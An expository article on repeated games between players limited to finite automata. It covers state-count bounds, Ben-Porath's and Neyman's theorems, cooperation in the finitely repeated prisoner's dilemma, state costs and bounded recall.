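The size of an automaton is its number of states. As Neyman notes, the smallest automaton for a plan has one state for each different reduced plan the player might have to continue with. A player who uses tit-for-tat always continues with either tit-for-tat or "defect now, then copy the other player", so two states are enough. No finite automaton can carry out the plan "cooperate if the other player has cooperated in at least half the rounds so far, and defect otherwise", because the other player's cooperations can outnumber their defections by any amount, and each amount requires a different continuation.

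A player limited to two states has 26 reduced plans in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with no last round. Always cooperating and always defecting need only one state each. The other plans need one cooperating state and one defecting state, and either can be the start state. At least one of the start state's two transitions must lead to the other state, which gives three possibilities. The other state's two transitions can each go to either state, which gives four. The total is 2 + 2 × 3 × 4 = 26. For n states, *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) counts n^(2n+1) × 2^n automata. Many of them carry out the same plan, but the number of different plans still grows like exp(n log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent.

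If the players' plans are limited to m1 and m2 states, the normal form is finite even if the game has no last round. Some pair of states must recur within m1 × m2 + 1 rounds, and from then on the play repeats. Every cell of the table therefore has a definite long-run average, and Nash's theorem and the minimax theorem apply.

In this setting, we have to compare complete automata to find out what a player can gain by deviating. We can't replace the table with a round-by-round calculation, because that method treats what remains after any history as a new game with all plans available. Suppose one player uses a two-state automaton, and both players have cooperated in the first two rounds. Either the automaton has stayed in its start state, or both of its states cooperate. Either way, it must keep cooperating for as long as the other player does, whereas a newly chosen automaton could defect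 at once.

O'Connell and Stearns (2003), in *On Finite Strategy Sets for Finitely Repeated Zero-Sum Games*, use a simpler limit, under which player 1 can mix over any K plans. After an opening action, the players face a shorter game of the same type, but player 1 has only those of the K plans that began with that action. We can work backwards if we keep track of how many plans are left. With automata, we would also have to keep track of which transitions the play has already fixed.

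### Matching pennies with automata of different sizes

In an unrestricted zero-sum game, a player secures the value by randomising afresh in every round. A player who mixes over automata randomises only once, before the game, and the chosen automaton's play against any given opposing automaton eventually repeats. An opponent with more states might detect the pattern and exploit it.

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that having somewhat more states gives a player no advantage in the limit. As both automata grow, the value of the restricted game converges to the value of the stage game, even if one automaton's size is a fixed power of the other's. Neyman's statement of the theorem requires only that the larger size grow more slowly than any exponential function of the smaller.

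The proof gives the smaller player a simple mixed strategy. In matching pennies, suppose player 1 has 1,000 states and player 2 has a million. Player 1 tosses 1,000 coins before the game and repeats the resulting sequence for ever, ignoring player 2. At the start of each run through the sequence, player 2's automaton is in one of a million states. From any one of them, the probability that player 1 loses more than 0.2 per round over the run is at most

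e^(−0.2² × 1000/2) = e^(−20)

or about two in a billion. The probability that this happens from at least one of the million states is therefore at most about 0.002. So with probability 0.998, player 2 cannot win more than 0.2 per round in any run, whatever the automaton has recorded about earlier ones. With n and m states and a permitted loss of ε, the bound is m × e^(−ε²n/2), which goes to zero unless m grows exponentially in n.

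Player 1 does not even need to randomize if its automaton is sufficiently larger than player 2's. Neyman shows that when m log m is small compared with n, some fixed sequence of length n secures approximately the value against every automaton with m states. One sequence is enough because player 2 has only about exp(m log m) plans.

Exponentially many states help player 2. In Ben-Porath's construction, as Makarov describes it, player 2 goes through a list of all n-state automata, assuming that player 1 uses the first and playing a best reply to it, then moving to the next after losing a round. The list is finite, so player 2 eventually reaches the automaton player 1 is using, or another whose best reply also keeps winning. This takes at most n^(2n+2) × 2^n states.

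Makarov reduces the number of states player 2 needs to 2^n times a power of n. Some automaton of this size wins all but finitely many rounds against every n-state automaton, and none with substantially fewer than 2^n states can. The reduction is possible because, as long as player 2 keeps winning, only the transitions that player 1's automaton makes after a loss matter, and n states allow at most n × 2^(n+1) patterns of such transitions.

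Once player 2 passes this threshold, the amount player 1 can guarantee in matching pennies falls from 0 to −1. In other zero-sum games, it falls to the most player 1 can guarantee without randomising, as if player 2 saw each action in advance. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) puts the general threshold near a^n, where a is the smaller of the two players' action counts.

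A much smaller size advantage can be decisive if actions change the state. In the Big Match, a stochastic game that David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson studied in 1968, player 2 chooses left or right in each round and player 1 decides whether to continue or stop. While player 1 continues, player 1 gets 1 in each round that player 2 chooses left and 0 in each round that player 2 chooses right. If player 1 stops, player 1 gets 1 in every round from then on if player 2 chose right in that round, and 0 if player 2 chose left. The value of the game is 1/2 when strategies are unrestricted. Neyman reports Mor Amitai's result that player 1 can get 1 with an automaton only polynomially larger than player 2's.

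This is because player 2's automaton enters a cycle while player 1 continues. If the cycle contains only left, player 1 gets 1 by continuing. Otherwise, player 1 can work out when player 2 will next play right and stop then. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) also considers limited-memory strategies in zero-sum stochastic games.

Ben-Porath's theorem implies that the folk theorem still holds for two-player games that are not zero-sum. If neither automaton is exponentially larger than the other, the equilibrium payoffs approach the usual set as the automata grow. With three players, restricting players to simple plans can make punishments harsher, because two punishers may be able to coordinate in a way that the third player cannot predict. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, study how much punishers can coordinate in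 this way when players recall only a limited number of rounds.

In an example of Neyman's with automata, players 1 and 2 can hold player 3 to a payoff of 5 by randomising independently, but to 4 if they correlate their actions. To correlate them, one of the two opens with a long random sequence and then keeps repeating it. The other, which has far more states than player 3, stores the sequence and chooses matching actions. Player 3 also sees the sequence but has too few states to store it.

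### Cooperation when the last round is known

In the unrestricted prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the players defect throughout, but limits on their automata can change this. Suppose they play 100 rounds and each player's automaton has between 2 and 99 states. If both use permanent retaliation, they cooperate in every round. As before, the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, after cooperating 99 times.

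An automaton needs 100 states to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the 100th, 99 for cooperating and one for defecting. If it were in the same state twice during the first 99 rounds, it would loop through cooperating states for as long as the other player cooperated. Neither player has 100 states, so it is an equilibrium for each to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever.

With 100 states, a player can count to the last round, and this equilibrium no longer holds. But Neyman proved in 1985 that cooperation is still possible under much weaker limits. For every whole number k, if T is large enough and both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some mixed equilibrium gives the players within 1/k of the cooperative payoff per round. The players can randomise among many long, mostly cooperative patterns of play, and an automaton that must be able to follow all of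 them has few states left for counting.

*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, a later paper by Neyman, requires a subexponential limit on the size of only one of the two automata. If both sizes also grow at least as fast as the number of rounds, the equilibrium payoffs approach the whole set of folk theorem payoffs as the game gets longer.

Cooperation in equilibrium requires some limit of this kind. In a game of T rounds, an automaton with 2^T − 1 states (about 1.3 × 10^30 for 100 rounds) can have a separate state for every sequence of the other player's actions, so it can carry out any reduced plan. If both players have that many states, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round.

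Neyman presents these results as a way to explain why people cooperate in experiments while still assuming that they maximise their payoffs. The simple version with 99 states is unconvincing as psychology, since people can easily count to a hundred. The version with polynomial limits avoids this objection, but it requires players to randomise over elaborate patterns, and nothing suggests that people do this in experiments.

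### When every state has a cost

Rubinstein's paper puts no limit on the number of states. Instead, each player cares first about the long-run average payoff and, among automata that give the same payoff, prefers the one with the fewest states. In a semi-perfect equilibrium, neither player wants to switch to another automaton at any round of the actual play, given that the other player's automaton continues from its current state.

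Permanent retaliation by both players is no longer even a Nash equilibrium. Neither player ever uses its punishment state, so either can save a state by switching to an automaton that always cooperates. The other player would then do better to defect.

Rubinstein proved that in a semi-perfect equilibrium, the players either defect forever or settle into a cycle of CD and DC that gives each of them an average payoff above 1, so permanent mutual cooperation is impossible.

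1. No player's state occurs twice within one cycle, since otherwise somebody could manage with fewer states.
2. The players change their actions at the same time. If player 2's action changed while player 1's stayed the same, player 1 could drop a state and use player 2's change as a signal of when to move on. The rounds of the cycle must therefore all be CC or DD, or all be CD or DC.
3. Suppose that the cycle contains only CC and DD, with CC at least once. Every state is in use during the cycle, so if a player defects when CC is due, the other's automaton can only jump to another point of the cycle. For the defection not to pay, the jump has to skip a stretch of rounds that is better than average. By joining such stretches end to end, Rubinstein eventually gets a whole number of cycles, which would have to be better than their own average.

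Players using two-state plans can take turns exploiting each other, for an average of 2 each. A player who has just cooperated defects next. A player who has just defected cooperates next if the other player cooperated, and otherwise defects again. One player starts by cooperating and the other by defecting. If a player refuses to cooperate when it is their turn, the other keeps defecting. This punishment needs no extra state, because the players already use the defecting state when they take turns. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused punishments to the decay of institutions and human abilities that are not used regularly.

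Nash equilibrium is less demanding because it considers only changes made at the start. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) derives strong necessary conditions for such equilibria. Players can cooperate if they use their punishment states at the beginning. They can defect once and then cooperate, returning to the start whenever the other player does something unexpected. After round one, however, the players no longer need the opening state for the prescribed play, so the equilibrium is not semi-perfect.

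In *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, Muhammad and Joseph (2026) subtract a fixed amount λ per state from each round's payoff. With the payoffs used here, players who defect once and then cooperate get 3 − 2λ. A player who switches to always defecting gets 1 and 4 in alternate rounds and uses only one state, for an average of 2.5 − λ. Cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium as long as λ is at most 1/2, and longer openings cannot raise that limit. Taking turns is a Nash equilibrium up to the same limit and is also semi-perfect.

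Muhammad and Joseph prove that when λ is above 2, only permanent defection is an equilibrium. Their conjecture implies the same for λ between 1/2 and 2, but they have checked the conjecture only by computer, for several sets of payoffs and automata with up to three states. They also show that any positive λ eliminates some of the payoffs that are possible when λ is 0. No equilibrium automaton has more than 1 + 3/λ states, so there are only finitely many equilibrium payoffs.

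### Playing against an opponent with no limits

Suppose only player 1 has to use simple plans. Neyman and Okada show that the payoff player 1 can guarantee depends on how fast the number of available plans grows. Let ψ(t) be the number of player 1's plans that differ within the first t rounds. ψ(t) stops growing if player 1 has a fixed number of states, and is doubly exponential in t if player 1's plans are unrestricted.

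If ψ(t) grows more slowly than any exponential function, randomising does not raise the payoff that player 1 can guarantee in the long run. Player 2 can list the plans consistent with player 1's actions so far and, in each round, predict the action that most of them prescribe. In a game with two actions, every wrong prediction eliminates at least half the list. If player 1 has ten states, Makarov's count gives at most 10^21 × 2^10 plans, or just under 2^80, so player 2 makes at most 79 wrong predictions. In matching pennies, player 1 then loses all but at most 79 rounds.

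Suppose ψ(t) grows like 2^(γt), with γ between 0 and 1. By Neyman and Okada's formula, player 1 can then guarantee at most γ − 1 per round in matching pennies. Some sets of plans achieve this limit by letting player 1 in effect toss a coin in a fraction γ of the rounds and play predictably in the others. O'Connell and Stearns find the same pattern with a fixed number of plans. With 1,024 plans for 100 rounds, player 1 can do no better than toss a fair coin ten times and then lose the other 90 rounds, for an expected total of −90.

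Neyman and Okada apply their result to players who recall only the most recent rounds. In matching pennies, if the number of rounds player 1 recalls in round t grows more slowly than half of log2(t), player 1 can guarantee only −1. If it grows faster than 2 × log2(t), player 1 can guarantee the value, 0, against an opponent who remembers everything. At round one million, these thresholds are about 10 and 40 rounds, so player 1 needs to recall only a small fraction of the past.

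Player 1 achieves this by following a sequence of coin tosses drawn before the game. Player 1 doesn't remember the whole past, but can find the current place in the sequence from the last few tosses if no block of that length occurs twice. Two given blocks of k tosses match with probability 2^(−k). There are about t²/2 pairs of blocks in t rounds, so repeats become unlikely once k exceeds 2 × log2(t). Some repeats are still likely early on, when recall is short, and Neyman and Okada deal with this by starting the random sequence late enough. The folk theorem also holds if both players' recall grows as a large enough multiple of log2(t).

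A plan with few states can still require unlimited recall. Permanent retaliation takes two states, but a defection in round one must still affect play in round one million. Barlo and Carmona (2004), in *Time Dependent Bounded Recall Strategies Are Enough*, point out that a player can avoid the need for unlimited recall by cooperating only if both players cooperated in the round before. They study the discounted prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as here and without randomisation. For each discount factor, there is a number M such that players can produce every subgame perfect play with plans that depend only on the last M rounds and the number of the current round.

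In the proof, players defect whenever the last M rounds don't match the intended play. This works if players can tell punishment apart from the intended play, which might include long runs of defection. But apart from permanent defection, no equilibrium play contains arbitrarily long runs of mutual defection, because a player who was supposed to cooperate just before a very long run would rather defect at once, since the reward for cooperating would be too far away.

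*Learning to Charge More* (2025), a paper on how firms with learning algorithms come to charge more than competitive prices, also limits recall to one round, so current prices can depend only on the previous round's. It gives a procedure for checking whether a given combination of such plans is subgame perfect.

### Whether the choice of limit is arbitrary

O'Connell and Stearns call the number of states a "very poor" measure of complexity apart from its simplicity. They compare three plans for matching pennies:

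| Plan | States | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Show heads once every 2^20 rounds, otherwise tails | 2^20 | 20 |
| Repeat a random list of 2^20 sides | 2^20 | 2^20 |
| Show heads for 2^20 rounds, then copy what the opponent did 2^20 rounds earlier | about 2^(2^20) | about 2^20 |

A counter and a list of a million random entries have the same number of states. The plan that copies old moves needs about as much memory as the list but has exponentially more states.

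This affects Ben-Porath's result because a player with n bits of memory can have up to 2^n states, so an exponential advantage in states may be only a modest advantage in memory. O'Connell and Stearns cite a 1989 result by Stearns that if player 1 has n bits, player 2 needs only a constant multiple of n bits to win, though the calculations between rounds are impractically long. Results about penalties for complexity depend just as much on how complexity is measured. Muhammad and Joseph report that when Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram counted the complexity of transitions as well as states, players had to use an equilibrium of the stage game in every round, which rules out taking turns.

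Rubinstein concedes that his measure is naive but defends it as a small step towards a theory of limited players. Neyman does not claim automata are better than other restrictions, since each has advantages and drawbacks. A stronger reply is to prove results that do not depend on the measure. O'Connell and Stearns allow player 1 any K plans for this reason, and Neyman and Okada's upper bounds hold for every set of plans with the given rate of growth.

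That reply works better for showing what limited players cannot do than what they can. Counting plans shows that an unlimited opponent will eventually predict a player who has too few. But a large set of plans may not contain useful ones, and Neyman and Okada note that whether a player can reach their bounds depends on which plans are in the set. Their result on recall shows how much a measure can leave out. At round one million, player 1 needs to look back only about 40 rounds, but the rule that turns those rounds into the next action contains about a million random entries that the measure does not count.
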